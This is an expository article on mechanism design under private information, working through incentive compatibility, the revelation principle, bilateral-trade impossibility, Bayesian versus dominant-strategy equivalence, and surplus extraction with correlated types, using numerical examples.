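# Mechanism design with private information: how agents' unobserved types limit the outcomes a planner can implement

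## Agents' types and the planner's problem

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for a group of people when the right decision depends on facts that only they know. Most of economics takes an institution such as an auction or a market as given and predicts what people will do in it. A mechanism designer starts with the outcome she wants and looks for rules that will produce it when people act in their own interests. Leonid Hurwicz founded the subject with papers published in 1960 and 1972, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who had developed much of the theory.

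*The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano 2003) starts with an auctioneer who wants each good to go to the buyer who values it most but cannot see how much anyone values it. A public authority considering a highway has to weigh its cost against what shorter journeys are worth to the people who will drive on it. A homeowner and a contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court cannot check. In each case a planner (also called the designer or the principal) wants the outcome to depend on facts that other people know. The planner need not be a separate person, since the homeowner and the contractor can write the rules themselves in a contract and leave the court only to enforce them.

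In the renovation, unlike in the auction, the owner and contractor know the same facts, and only the court does not. When at least three agents all know the relevant facts, a planner can implement any outcome rule as an equilibrium. She asks each agent to report all the facts and ignores a single dissenting report, so nobody gains by lying alone. Palfrey (1995), in *Implementation Theory*, calls this an agreement mechanism and points out that a unanimous lie is also an equilibrium. The mechanism doesn't work in the auction, because each buyer alone knows his own valuation and the planner cannot check his report against anyone else's.

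### Types and the common prior

Suppose Ann and Bob have to make a decision together. Ann knows her own tastes but not Bob's, so her best choice depends on her beliefs about his tastes, her beliefs about his beliefs about hers, and so on without end. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi avoided this regress by representing everything an agent privately knows as a single variable, the agent's type, which determines his preferences, his information and his beliefs about the other agents' types. Because those types also determine beliefs, an agent's type implies his beliefs at every level. Harsanyi then treated the game as though chance first drew a type for each agent and showed each agent only his own, so uncertainty about another person can be analyzed with ordinary probability as uncertainty about a draw.

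*Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1989) defines an agent's type as his preferences together with his information about the other agents. Two types of the same agent may therefore have the same preferences and differ only in what they know. Palfrey suggests financial trading as a natural example, since much there depends on what traders know about what other traders know.

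A type profile lists one type for each agent, θ = (θ1, ..., θn), and Θ is the set of all profiles that can occur. Chance draws the profile from a probability distribution p, the common prior, which all the agents share before they learn their own types. When agent i learns θi, he updates by Bayes' rule. Write θ−i for the types of everybody else. His belief about them is then

p(θ−i | θi) = p(θi, θ−i) / Σ p(θi, θ′−i),

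where the sum runs over every list θ′−i that the others might have.

An agent can sometimes learn a lot about the others' types from his own. Dutta and Vohra (2001), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, describe an economy of three consumers, each of type a or type b. The prior puts probability 1/3 on each of the three profiles with exactly one a, and zero on the other five. A consumer of type a therefore knows the whole profile, while a consumer of type b knows that one of the other two is the a and thinks either equally likely. When types are independent, an agent learns nothing about the others' types from his own.

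The common prior is a strong assumption because it implies that two agents can hold different beliefs only if they have learned different things. Dutta and Vohra make a weaker assumption in their general model, where each agent may have his own prior as long as all agents agree on which profiles have probability zero.

### Two agents and three outcomes

An example from Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, illustrates the remaining definitions, with the names and letters changed. Ann is of type A1 or A2, and Bob is of type B1 or B2. Each agent's two types are equally likely, and the agents' types are independent, so each of the four profiles has probability 1/4. The planner must pick outcome x, y or z, and the agents' payoffs are as follows.

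| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, type A1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann, type A2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Bob, type B1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, type B2 | 2 | 1 | −8 |

Agents value a gamble by its average payoff. A coin toss between x and z is worth 4.5 to A2, more than the 4 she gets from y for certain. There are no transfers (money payments to or from the agents), so the planner's only tool is the choice of outcome.

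A1 and both of Bob's types rank the outcomes x, y, z from best to worst, while A2 ranks them in the reverse order. Bob's types differ only in how much they dislike z. Moving from y to z lowers B1's utility by one unit and B2's by nine.

A social choice rule is a function f that assigns to each type profile the outcome the planner aims for there. In the example the rule is this:

| | Bob is B1 | Bob is B2 |
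|---|---|---|
| Ann is A1 | x | y |
| Ann is A2 | z | y |

If Bob is B2, the planner wants the middling outcome y whatever Ann's type. If Bob is B1, the planner wants Ann's favourite. At three of the four profiles, f picks the outcome with the largest total payoff. The exception is (A1, B2), where f picks y, which gives Ann and Bob 1 each, although x would give them 2 each. A planner who could observe types would be unlikely to choose y there.

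### Private and interdependent values

Each row of the payoff table depends on one agent's type and on nothing else. Economists then say that the agents have private values, and write agent i's payoff from outcome o as ui(o, θi). With interdependent values the payoff is ui(o, θ), and the other agents' types enter it too. (Older papers often call this case common values.)

Palfrey gives two examples that differ only in whether a voter's preference depends on the other voters' types. In both, three voters choose between a and b, and each is of type α or type β. In the private-values version, an α voter prefers a and a β voter prefers b. In the other version, everyone prefers a if at least two of the three are α, and everyone prefers b otherwise. A voter in the second version cannot be sure what he wants until he learns something about the others, so his type is more like evidence held by one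 juror than like a taste. Dutta and Vohra's example with three consumers is similar, since the first consumer gets 50% more utility from every good when the third is of type a.

### Mechanisms, strategies and equilibrium

The planner cannot apply f directly, because she does not see θ. She can only write rules and commit to them. A mechanism consists of a set Mi of possible moves for each agent i and a function g that turns the agents' moves into an outcome, g(m1, ..., mn). In a direct mechanism, each agent's only move is to report a type, truthfully or not.

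A strategy for agent i is a function si that assigns a move to each of his types. Bob's strategy covers B1 even when he knows that he is B2, because Ann does not know his type. She has to consider what he would do as either type when choosing her own move.

The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if no type of any agent can raise his average payoff by moving differently while the others keep to their strategies. In symbols, for every agent i, every type θi and every alternative move mi,

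Σ p(θ−i | θi) ui(g(si(θi), s−i(θ−i)), θ) ≥ Σ p(θ−i | θi) ui(g(mi, s−i(θ−i)), θ),

with both sums over θ−i.

In a simple ballot, Ann and Bob each write x or y on a slip of paper. The outcome is x if both write x, and y otherwise. Suppose A1 writes x, A2 writes y, and Bob writes x whichever type he is. Bob then gets x half the time and y half the time, an average of 1.5, whereas writing y would give him 1. A1 gets 2 by writing x and would get 1 by writing y. A2 gets 4 by writing y and would get 0 by writing x. Nobody can gain by changing, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. The outcome is x when Ann is A1 and y when she is A2, which matches f at (A1, B1) and (A2, B2) but does not match it at the other two profiles.

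The same ballot has a second equilibrium, in which everybody writes y regardless of type. One slip is not enough to bring about x, so no one gains by being the only person to write it. A planner who wants to implement a rule f can therefore look for a mechanism with at least one equilibrium that gives f(θ) at every profile θ, or she can require every equilibrium of the mechanism to do so, which economists call full implementation.

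### Histories and the consistent set

A planner can also question the agents one after another, and then what she knows changes as she goes. A history h is the sequence of moves made so far, and the empty history ∅ is the situation before anyone has moved. The consistent set Θ(h) contains the type profiles that could have produced h, given the agents' strategies. It starts with every possible profile, and each move removes the profiles whose agents would have moved otherwise:

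Θ(∅) = Θ,

Θ(h, m) = the profiles θ in Θ(h) at which agent i's strategy prescribes m after h,

where i is the agent who makes the move m.

Suppose the ballot changes so that Ann writes first and shows her slip, while both agents keep their strategies from the first equilibrium. At the start, Θ(∅) contains four type profiles. Ann writes x, which A2 would not have done, so (A2, B1) and (A2, B2) are ruled out. Bob then also writes x, but this rules out nothing because both of his types would have written it. The planner is left with (A1, B1) and (A1, B2), so she never learns Bob's type.

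How much a move rules out depends on the agents' strategies. If both of Ann's types had planned to write x, her x would have removed nothing from the consistent set. If both had planned to write y, an x would have left the set empty, because no profile could have produced that move. The strategies don't determine what to believe after such a move, so theorists have to add an assumption about it.

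Each agent's move depends only on his own type, so it can rule out only his own types. When every combination of types is possible, as in the example, Θ(h) is therefore always the product of a set of Ann's types and a set of Bob's. Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, use sets of this form to study a group that votes on whether to replace a standing arrangement. For each voter, they take the set of types who would vote to accept. If everyone votes yes, the remaining profiles are exactly those made up of these types. Since a single no would keep the old arrangement, each voter has to judge the proposal as if the profile lay in that smaller set.

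Θ(h) specifies which profiles are possible but not how likely they are. If the agents do not randomise, the probability of each surviving profile is its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all surviving profiles. If they do randomise, a move can change the relative odds of two profiles without ruling out either.

The consistent set describes what the planner can infer, since he sees every move and has no type of his own. An agent, by contrast, knows his own type from the start, and Dutta and Vohra write Pi(θi) for the set of possible profiles that contain it. If he then learns that the true profile lies in some set E, he keeps only the profiles in both sets and rescales their probabilities. After Ann's open x, two profiles remain possible for the planner, but only (A1, B1) remains possible for Bob if his type is B1.

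An agent can also know less than the planner in some respects, because he may not see every move. If the slips go back in sealed envelopes and the planner opens Ann's, the planner learns that Ann is A1. Bob, who has seen nothing, still thinks A1 and A2 equally likely.

A planner who hears the agents in private can choose what to pass on. Suppose Ann and Bob have both told her their types truthfully, and she announces only that the numbers of their types match. An outsider then knows that the profile is either (A1, B1) or (A2, B2), while Ann and Bob can each work out which. An open vote could not narrow the outsider's possibilities to these two profiles, because they do not form a product set. Serrano and Vohra show that a mediator who collects reports can, unlike a plain vote, organise challenges to a standing arrangement over sets of this kind.

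### What to ask about f

The obvious way to carry out f is to ask Ann and Bob for their types and apply f to their reports, but they may not tell the truth. The strange choice of y at (A1, B2) may be a mistake in the rule, or it may be necessary to get honest reports at the other profiles. Even if the truth is each agent's best report when the odds are even, it might not be for a Bob of type B1 who is nearly sure that Ann is A2, and the planner may not know what Bob believes. The agents' incentives could also change if their types were correlated or if Bob had a document proving his type. The reporting game might also have a second equilibrium, as the ballot did, in which the planner gets something other than f.

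The planner could instead question the agents one at a time. It may then matter whom she asks first, how many of the four type profiles she needs to tell apart, and whether an agent who cannot follow a calculation involving averages can still see which answer is best.

Holmstrom and Myerson asked whether agents who already know their own types might vote unanimously to replace a rule like f with another, and they called a rule durable if it can withstand such a vote. The planner may also be tempted to abandon the rule. If she learns that the profile is (A1, B2), she can see that x would be better for both agents than the y she promised, and Ann and Bob may take this into account when they decide what to tell her.

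## When truthful reporting is in each agent's interest

Suppose the planner asks Ann and Bob privately for their types and applies f to their reports. If the others are truthful, an agent of type θi gets f(θi, θ−i) by telling the truth and f(θ′i, θ−i) by claiming to be θ′i. He doesn't know θ−i, so he compares averages. The rule f is Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every agent i and every pair of types θi and θ′i,

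Σ p(θ−i | θi) ui(f(θi, θ−i), θ) ≥ Σ p(θ−i | θi) ui(f(θ′i, θ−i), θ),

with both sums over θ−i. The true type θi sets the probabilities and payoffs on both sides, because a lie changes the outcome but not the liar's tastes or beliefs.

The running example has four such inequalities, one for each type of each agent. If A1 tells the truth, she gets x or y with equal odds, which is worth (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 to her. If she claims to be A2, she gets z or y, worth 0.5.

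| | Average payoff from the truth | Average payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, type A1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ann, type A2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Bob, type B1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob, type B2 | 1 | −3 |

B1 is indifferent and the others strictly prefer the truth. Since the constraint only requires that lying not pay, f passes.

The planner chooses y at (A1, B2), even though both agents would prefer x there, because B1 is indifferent between reporting truthfully and claiming to be B2. If the planner chose x there instead, a Bob of type B1 who claimed to be B2 would get x when facing A1 and y when facing A2, for an average payoff of 1.5, and he would lie. Even a small probability of x at that profile would make him lie.

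Without transfers, the planner can't do better than f, even by changing several entries at once or using lotteries. Under f the total payoffs at the four profiles add up to 20, an average of 5. For any other incentive-compatible rule, let S be the sum of its four totals plus three times B1's gain from telling the truth rather than lying, summed over Ann's two types. That gain is never negative, so S is at least as large as the sum of the rule's four totals. S can also be written as a sum of one term per profile. Whatever the planner chooses, these terms are at most 10 at (A1, B1), 9 at (A2, B1), −1 at (A1, B2) and 2 at (A2, B2), so S is at most 20. A planner who could see types would reach 22, so private information lowers Ann and Bob's average combined payoff by half a unit.

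### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, any outcome rule that results from a Bayesian equilibrium of some mechanism is itself Bayesian incentive compatible. So if f had failed the test, no other procedure, even one with rounds of voting or bargaining, could have produced f in a Bayesian equilibrium.

Start with any mechanism, with moves Mi and outcome function g, and any Bayesian equilibrium s of it. Together they produce the rule

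f(θ) = g(s1(θ1), ..., sn(θn)).

Suppose the planner plays the game on the agents' behalf. She asks each agent for his type, finds the move that his equilibrium strategy prescribes for the reported type, and applies g to these moves. If all agents are truthful, the outcome is f(θ). If agent i reports θ′i and the others are truthful, she plays si(θ′i) for him, and the outcome is g(si(θ′i), s−i(θ−i)) = f(θ′i, θ−i).

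But agent i could have made the move si(θ′i) himself in the original game. In equilibrium no alternative move mi raises his average payoff, and si(θ′i) is one of the alternatives. Setting mi = si(θ′i) in the equilibrium condition gives

Σ p(θ−i | θi) ui(g(si(θi), s−i(θ−i)), θ) ≥ Σ p(θ−i | θi) ui(g(si(θ′i), s−i(θ−i)), θ),

and replacing each g(...) with the matching value of f turns this into the incentive constraint. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, makes the point in words: an agent who gained by lying to the planner would already have gained by lying to himself in the original game.

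The ballot in which A1 writes x, A2 writes y and Bob always writes x becomes a direct mechanism that gives x if Ann reports A1 and y if she reports A2, and ignores Bob's report. The planner learns more from the direct mechanism because truthful reports cut the consistent set to a single profile, which includes Bob's type, and the ballot did not reveal that.

Several economists independently found the revelation principle in the late 1970s, building on ideas of Allan Gibbard and Robert Aumann. Harris and Townsend (1981), in *Resource Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, proved a version for mechanisms with many stages, where agents watch one another's moves and update their beliefs. The final outcomes must still satisfy the incentive constraint computed from each agent's initial beliefs, and a direct mechanism can produce any outcomes that do.

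The revelation principle lets a theorist make claims about every conceivable procedure by checking a list of inequalities. It doesn't imply that a planner should use a direct mechanism in practice, since a direct mechanism may also have untruthful equilibria and relies on her keeping each report confidential until she has them all.

### What an agent would do if he knew more

Truthful reporting under f depends on keeping Ann's report from Bob. Suppose Ann reports first and Bob, whose type is B1, hears her say A2. Telling the truth gives him z, worth 0, while claiming to be B2 gives him y, worth 1. If she had said A1, the truth would have given him x, worth 2, and the lie would still have been worth 1. Without hearing her report, B1 tells the truth when he thinks A1 and A2 equally likely, but he would lie if he thought A2 even slightly more likely.

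Ex post incentive compatibility removes the averaging. It requires

ui(f(θi, θ−i), θ) ≥ ui(f(θ′i, θ−i), θ)

at every profile θ and for every lie θ′i, so that no agent would regret his honesty after learning everyone else's type. The rule f fails at (A2, B1). Ann's own constraints hold at all four profiles, so the planner could safely let her hear Bob's answer before she gives hers.

An ex post constraint still assumes that the others tell the truth. Truth is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever they report. Write r−i for any list of reports from the others, true or false. The requirement is then

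ui(f(θi, r−i), θ) ≥ ui(f(θ′i, r−i), θ)

for every θ, θ′i and r−i. The best-known example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so by bidding his true value he wins exactly when the price is below it.

With private values, dominant-strategy and ex post incentive compatibility are equivalent, because agent i's payoff depends on the others only through their reports, and any list of reports is also a list of types they might truly have. With interdependent values, the two conditions can differ. In Palfrey's example, three voters all prefer a if at least two of them are α types, and all prefer b otherwise. Suppose the planner asks for types and chooses a if at least two voters report α, and b otherwise. This rule is ex post incentive compatible, since everyone gets the outcome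 they want when all report honestly. But suppose voter 1 is β, the other two are α, and one of them lies and reports β. Voter 1 prefers a and can get it only by lying as well, so truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy for him.

Any rule that makes truth a dominant strategy is ex post incentive compatible, and any ex post incentive-compatible rule is Bayesian incentive compatible whatever the agents' beliefs. The voting rule is ex post incentive compatible, although truth is not a dominant strategy under it. When the odds are even, f is Bayesian incentive compatible but not ex post incentive compatible.

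### Payments and monotonicity

A planner who can pay or charge the agents has more room. Suppose that agents value money equally at every level of wealth, so that a payment simply adds to the payoff from the outcome. Fix what the others report. Let type θi get outcome o and payment t, and let type θ′i get o′ and t′. With private values, neither type gains by posing as the other if

ui(o, θi) + t ≥ ui(o′, θi) + t′ and ui(o′, θ′i) + t′ ≥ ui(o, θ′i) + t.

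Add the two inequalities. The payments cancel, leaving

ui(o, θi) − ui(o′, θi) ≥ ui(o, θ′i) − ui(o′, θ′i).

Under any payment scheme, whichever of the two types gets o must be the one that gains more from having o instead of o′.

In an auction or a sale it takes a simpler form. Let Q(v) be the average chance that a buyer gets the object when she reports the value v, and T(v) her average payment. The same addition gives

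(v − v′)(Q(v) − Q(v′)) ≥ 0,

so a buyer with a higher value must have at least as high a chance of getting the object. Economists call this monotonicity. For Bayesian incentive compatibility the average chance Q has to be monotone. For a dominant strategy, the chance has to be monotone for each possible list of the others' reports. When values differ along a single scale like this, monotonicity is also sufficient, in the sense that the planner can always find payments that make the truth optimal.

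The rule f satisfies the condition for Bob. When Ann is A2, f gives z to B1 and y to B2. B1 values y one unit more than z, and B2 values it nine units more, so z goes to the type who loses less by getting it. If a rule gave z to B2 and y to B1, no payments could give both types a reason to report truthfully.

Payments also remove the need to choose y at (A1, B2). The planner can choose x there, as she would if she saw types, and have Ann pay Bob one unit whenever the outcome is z. When Ann is A1, the outcome is x whatever Bob reports. When she is A2, B1 gets 1 whether he lies or tells the truth, while B2 gets 1 from the truth and −7 from lying. Ann still prefers the truth at every profile, because A2 gains far more than one unit from z. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy for both, and the total payoff averages 5.5, which recovers the half unit lost to private information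 when transfers were banned.

### A sale that private information spoils

Money solves Ann and Bob's problem partly because nobody in the example can refuse to take part. Suppose instead that a seller and a buyer can each refuse. Giving up an object costs the seller 0 or 4, and the buyer values it at 1 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. Myerson uses this case in his lecture, with amounts twenty times as large.

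Suppose a seller's cost is 0 or 4 and a buyer's value is 1 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the cost is 4 and the value is 1. The gains in the other three cases are 1, 5 and 1, so a planner who could see types would produce an average gain of 7/4 = 1.75. If the planner instead asks for both numbers and sets the price halfway between them, a seller with cost 0 does better by lying when the buyer is honest. Reporting truthfully earns him 0.5 or 2.5, an average of 1.5. If he claims that his cost is 4, he sells half the time at 4.5, an average of 2.25.

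Changing the prices will not help. A buyer with value 5 can always claim that her value is 1. If trade is efficient, she will then get the object half the time, whenever the seller's cost is 0, on terms that leave a buyer with value 1 no worse off than if she had walked away. The object is worth 4 more to her than to that buyer, so lying gains her at least 4 × 1/2 = 2, and she must gain at least as much from telling the truth. Averaged over her two types, the buyer must therefore gain at least 1. Similarly, a seller with cost 0 can claim a cost of 4 and still sell half the time, so the seller must also gain at least 1 on average. Together they must gain at least 2, but trade creates only 1.75 on average. By the revelation principle, no bargaining procedure can give efficient trade here unless an outsider puts in money.

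An outsider who puts in 0.25 on average is enough:

| Seller's cost, buyer's value | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4, 1 | no trade | no trade |

The outsider gains 1, loses 3 and gains 1 in the three cases with trade. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for both traders. The traders could instead cover the outsider's expected loss themselves by each paying 1/8 in advance, but then a buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 4 would expect to lose by taking part, so they would stay away.

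*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), contains the general theorem. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, each can fall anywhere in an interval, and the two intervals overlap. Then no mechanism is at once Bayesian incentive compatible, acceptable to every type of both traders, and efficient, unless somebody outside subsidises it. If F1 is the cumulative distribution of the cost and F2 that of the value, the smallest subsidy is

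∫ (1 − F2(t)) F1(t) dt,

taken over the range where the intervals overlap. When both are uniform between 0 and 1 it comes to 1/6, which happens to equal the entire average gain from efficient trade.

Earlier results show that Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem depends on the requirement they added, the traders' right to refuse. William Vickrey had shown that a planner cannot in general combine dominant strategies, efficiency and no outside money. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found that she can achieve efficiency without outside money if she settles for Bayesian incentives, but some traders may then expect to lose.

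In the uniform case, the planner does best by having the object change hands only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of the efficient amount. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a game with this outcome, in which both traders name a price and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. Although the traders shade their prices, the outcomes are the same as in a mechanism where both report truthfully and trade only when the gains are at least 1/4.

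The theorem doesn't cover cases with only a few possible types, where efficient trade may or may not be possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 gives efficient trade. In Myerson's example, whether efficient trade is possible depends on who owns the object. If the person who values it at 1 or 5 owns it and the other values it at 0 or 4, they should trade only when the values are 1 and 4, and a take-it-or-leave-it price of 2.5 achieves that. Ronald Coase had argued that without transaction costs the initial allocation of property would not affect efficiency. Myerson treats incentive constraints as a source of such costs.

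The assumption that money adds to payoffs one for one also matters, and it is questionable for real sales. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed traders can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. They argue that empirically realistic levels of risk aversion suffice even when each trader has substantial private information. When the two valuations are close, the efficient outcome is a lottery over who gets the object, and their mechanism uses the odds of that lottery to induce honest reports.

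For risk-neutral traders in the four-case example, Myerson finds the best symmetric plan. Trade is certain when the cost is 0 and the value is 5, at a price of 2.5. In the two cases where the gain is 1, trade occurs with probability 5/6, at a price of 1 when the cost is 0 and 4 when the cost is 4. A seller with cost 0 then expects 5/3 whether or not he lies. But the plan depends on confidential reports. If this seller learned that the buyer had reported 5, he would claim a cost of 4 and expect 5/6 × 4 = 3.33 instead of 2.5.

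### Replacing a Bayesian rule with a dominant-strategy one

A planner may prefer a dominant-strategy mechanism, in which no agent needs to think about the others. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) proves that every Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy equivalent if types are independent, values are private, each type is a single number, payoffs are linear in that number, and transfers are available. Two mechanisms are equivalent here if every type of every agent has the same average payoff in both, and the average total payoff from the outcomes is also the same. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent had proved the result for single-object auctions in 2010.

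The planner can construct the equivalent of f by keeping f's outcomes and adding a transfer when Bob reports B1, paying him one unit if Ann reports A2 and charging him one unit if she reports A1. B1 now gets 1 at either of Ann's types, whether or not he lies, and B2 never gains from lying. The payment and the charge are equally likely, so B1's average payoff is still 1 and the planner breaks even on average.

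In other cases the outcomes have to change too. Gershkov and colleagues describe a symmetric auction with two bidders, each equally likely to have a low or high value. A bidder's chance of winning is as follows:

| | Rival is low | Rival is high |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder is low | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bidder is high | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each row averages 3/8 over the rival's type, so a bidder's average chance of winning does not fall as their value rises, and the rule can be made Bayesian incentive compatible. But against a low rival, a high bidder is less likely to win than a low one, so truthful reporting cannot be a dominant strategy. Replacing all four entries with 3/8 keeps both row averages the same and makes truthful reporting possible as a dominant strategy.

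The general proof finds such a replacement by minimising the sum of squares of the entries while holding the averages fixed. Suppose the resulting table gave a higher type a smaller probability than a lower type against some reports. Since the averages are monotone, the higher type would have to get a larger probability than the lower type against some other reports. Shifting a little probability between the two types in both places would preserve the averages and reduce the sum of squares, so the original sum could not have been minimal.

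Myerson's trading plan has an equivalent of this kind as well. The probabilities of trade are already monotone for each report, so only the payments have to change:

| Seller's cost, buyer's value | Chance of trade | Buyer pays if they trade | Seller receives if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 5 | 1 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| 4, 5 | 5/6 | 5 | 4 |

Each trader now does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports, and every type expects the same profit as before. But the planner collects more than she pays out in two cases and loses 5/3 in the third. Her budget balances only on average, whereas in the original plan the buyer paid the seller directly. The definition of equivalence ignores this difference, which would matter to two traders with no outside party to cover the loss.

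The equivalence also breaks down when its assumptions fail. Gershkov and colleagues adapt an example of Eric Maskin's in which each of two bidders receives a signal of 1 or 10, and the object is worth a bidder's own signal plus twice the other's. Efficiency would give the object to the bidder with the lower signal, but incentive constraints prevent a bidder's average chance of winning from falling as his signal rises. The best Bayesian rule withholds the object when both signals are low. That lowers a low bidder's average chance, so the planner can favour him against a high rival without violating the constraint. This rule yields an average total value of 16.875, while the best ex post rule, a coin toss, yields 16.5. In another of their examples, two bidders compete for two units and each bidder's type consists of two numbers. The seller's best Bayesian revenue is 191/45, slightly more than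 her best dominant-strategy revenue of 190/45, so equivalence fails there too.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, settled exactly which preferences guarantee equivalence when the numbers of types and prizes are finite, types are independent and the planner can use transfers. Equivalence holds in every such environment if and only if the payoff of type t from prize x has the form

M(t)a(x) + b(t) + c(x).

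The only difference between types that affects their incentives is then how strongly they care about a single ranking of the prizes, captured by a(x). The formula always fits when there are only two types or two prizes, so equivalence holds for Ann and Bob whatever their payoffs. With at least three of each, almost all payoff functions violate the formula, and equivalence can fail. In Whitmeyer's counterexample, two agents with three equally likely types have opposite tastes over three alternatives. A Bayesian mechanism produces an average total of 2/3, while no dominant-strategy mechanism with the same expected payoffs for each type exceeds 5/9. Equivalence is therefore a special property, although common models of auctions and public projects have it.

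Even where equivalence holds, the planner may have to randomise. In *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, Yang and Yang (2025) prove that, with two agents, two alternatives and continuously varying types, a Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy equivalent without lotteries only if both mechanisms choose the same alternative at practically every type profile. A planner who wants to replace any other Bayesian mechanism with a dominant-strategy equivalent therefore has to use lotteries, and the agents have to trust her to run them honestly.

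Those results all assume that the planner knows how types are distributed. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, drop that assumption and study a seller with one object who knows only a summary statistic about bidders' values. They compare revenue guarantees instead of rewriting a given mechanism, and ask how much a dominant-strategy auction can secure under the worst distribution that fits the statistic. Their benchmark is the lowest revenue, across all distributions that fit the statistic, that the best Bayesian auction would earn if the seller knew the distribution. No mechanism that lets bidders opt out can guarantee more than this.

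The two numbers are equal. If the seller knows the average second-highest value, an ordinary second-price auction earns that amount under every distribution that fits, and under one of them even the best Bayesian auction earns no more. If she knows the average highest value instead, she should run a second-price auction with a randomly drawn reserve price, below which she won't sell. A fixed reserve would do badly if many bidders had values just under it, and drawing it at random spreads that risk.

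Both results still hold when bidders' values are correlated in a way the seller does not know. If she knows how they are correlated, the equivalence generally fails, because she can use one bidder's report to check another's.

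## Checking a report against correlated types or hard evidence

A planner can check one agent's report against another's if their types are correlated, but not if they are independent. Someone who would use a new footbridge every day may well think that his neighbour would too, and a planner who knows this can make it expensive for him to misreport how much he would use it. Myerson noticed in 1981 that correlation weakens the advantage of private information. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out when a seller can earn as much on average as if she knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

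### A side bet on the other agent's report

Neeman (2004) explains the method in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* with two agents who must decide whether to build something they would share, such as a footbridge. The bridge is worth 0 to a low type and 1 to a high type, and each agent is equally likely to be either. It costs 0.9, so it is worth building whenever at least one agent is a high type. Either agent may refuse to take part, and the agents' payments must cover the cost on average.

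If types are independent, the planner can't collect enough to build the bridge every time she should. A low type pays nothing on average, because he can refuse. A high type who poses as low therefore gets the bridge free whenever the other agent is high, which is half the time. To get him to report truthfully, the planner has to leave him an expected gain of at least 1/2, so she can collect at most 1/2 from him on average. Each agent is high half the time, so together they pay at most 1/2 on average, but building the bridge with probability 3/4 costs 0.675 on average.

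Now suppose each agent thinks that the other has the same type as he does with probability 2/3. The planner charges 1 to anyone who reports high. Anyone who reports low pays nothing for the bridge but must accept a side bet, which pays him k if the other agent reports low and costs him 2k if the other reports high. A low type expects

(2/3)k − (1/3)2k = 0

from the bet, while a high type who poses as low expects

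(1/3)k − (2/3)2k = −k.

A high type who reports low would still get a free bridge whenever the other agent is high, which is worth 2/3 to him, so any k of at least 2/3 deters him. Both agents report truthfully, and the planner builds exactly when the bridge is worth its cost. She collects 1 on average, spends 0.6 and keeps 0.4, which is the entire surplus. This is called full surplus extraction, though the planner could instead return the 0.4 to the agents in equal shares.

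Neeman also shows how to make telling the truth a dominant strategy. In a simplified form of his mechanism, an agent pays 1 if he alone reports high and nothing otherwise. His report matters only when the other agent reports low. He is then choosing whether to buy the bridge for 1, so he does best by telling the truth. A high type expects to gain 2/3 under these rules. The planner recovers this gain by imposing the bet with k = 2/3 on both agents, whatever they report. The bet is fair to a low type and costs a high type 2/3 on average. Each agent's bet depends only on the other's report, so he can't improve his odds by lying.

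Side bets can support rules that ordinary payments can't. In the running example, no payments could get Bob to report truthfully if the planner chose y for B1 and z for B2 when Ann is A2. But the payments cancel out of the incentive constraints only if both of Bob's types expect the same payment from the same report. Suppose instead that B1 thinks Ann is A1 with probability 2/3 and B2 thinks so with probability 1/3, and that the planner chooses x whenever Ann is A1. B2 could then claim to be B1 and get y instead of z two-thirds of the time, a gain of 6. To prevent this, the planner can require anyone who reports B1 to accept a bet that pays 6 if Ann reports A1 and costs 12 if she reports A2. The bet is fair to B1 and costs B2 an average of 6, so neither type gains by lying.

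### Convex independence

With two types, the method works whenever their beliefs differ at all. With more types, the planner needs a bet that is fair to one type and unfavourable to every other type who might imitate him. If z(θ−i) is the amount that the bettor pays when the others report θ−i, she needs

Σ p(θ−i | θi) z(θ−i) = 0 and Σ p(θ−i | θ′i) z(θ−i) > 0 for every θ′i ≠ θi.

*Surplus Extraction with Behavioral Types* (Pastrian, 2021) uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to show that such a bet exists exactly when the belief of θi is not a weighted average of the beliefs of the agent's other types. If it is a weighted average, any bet that is fair to θi is also fair on average across the types in the mixture, so they can't all expect to lose money on it. Otherwise, the planner finds the bet z and multiplies it by a number large enough that a liar's expected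 loss outweighs any gain from lying.

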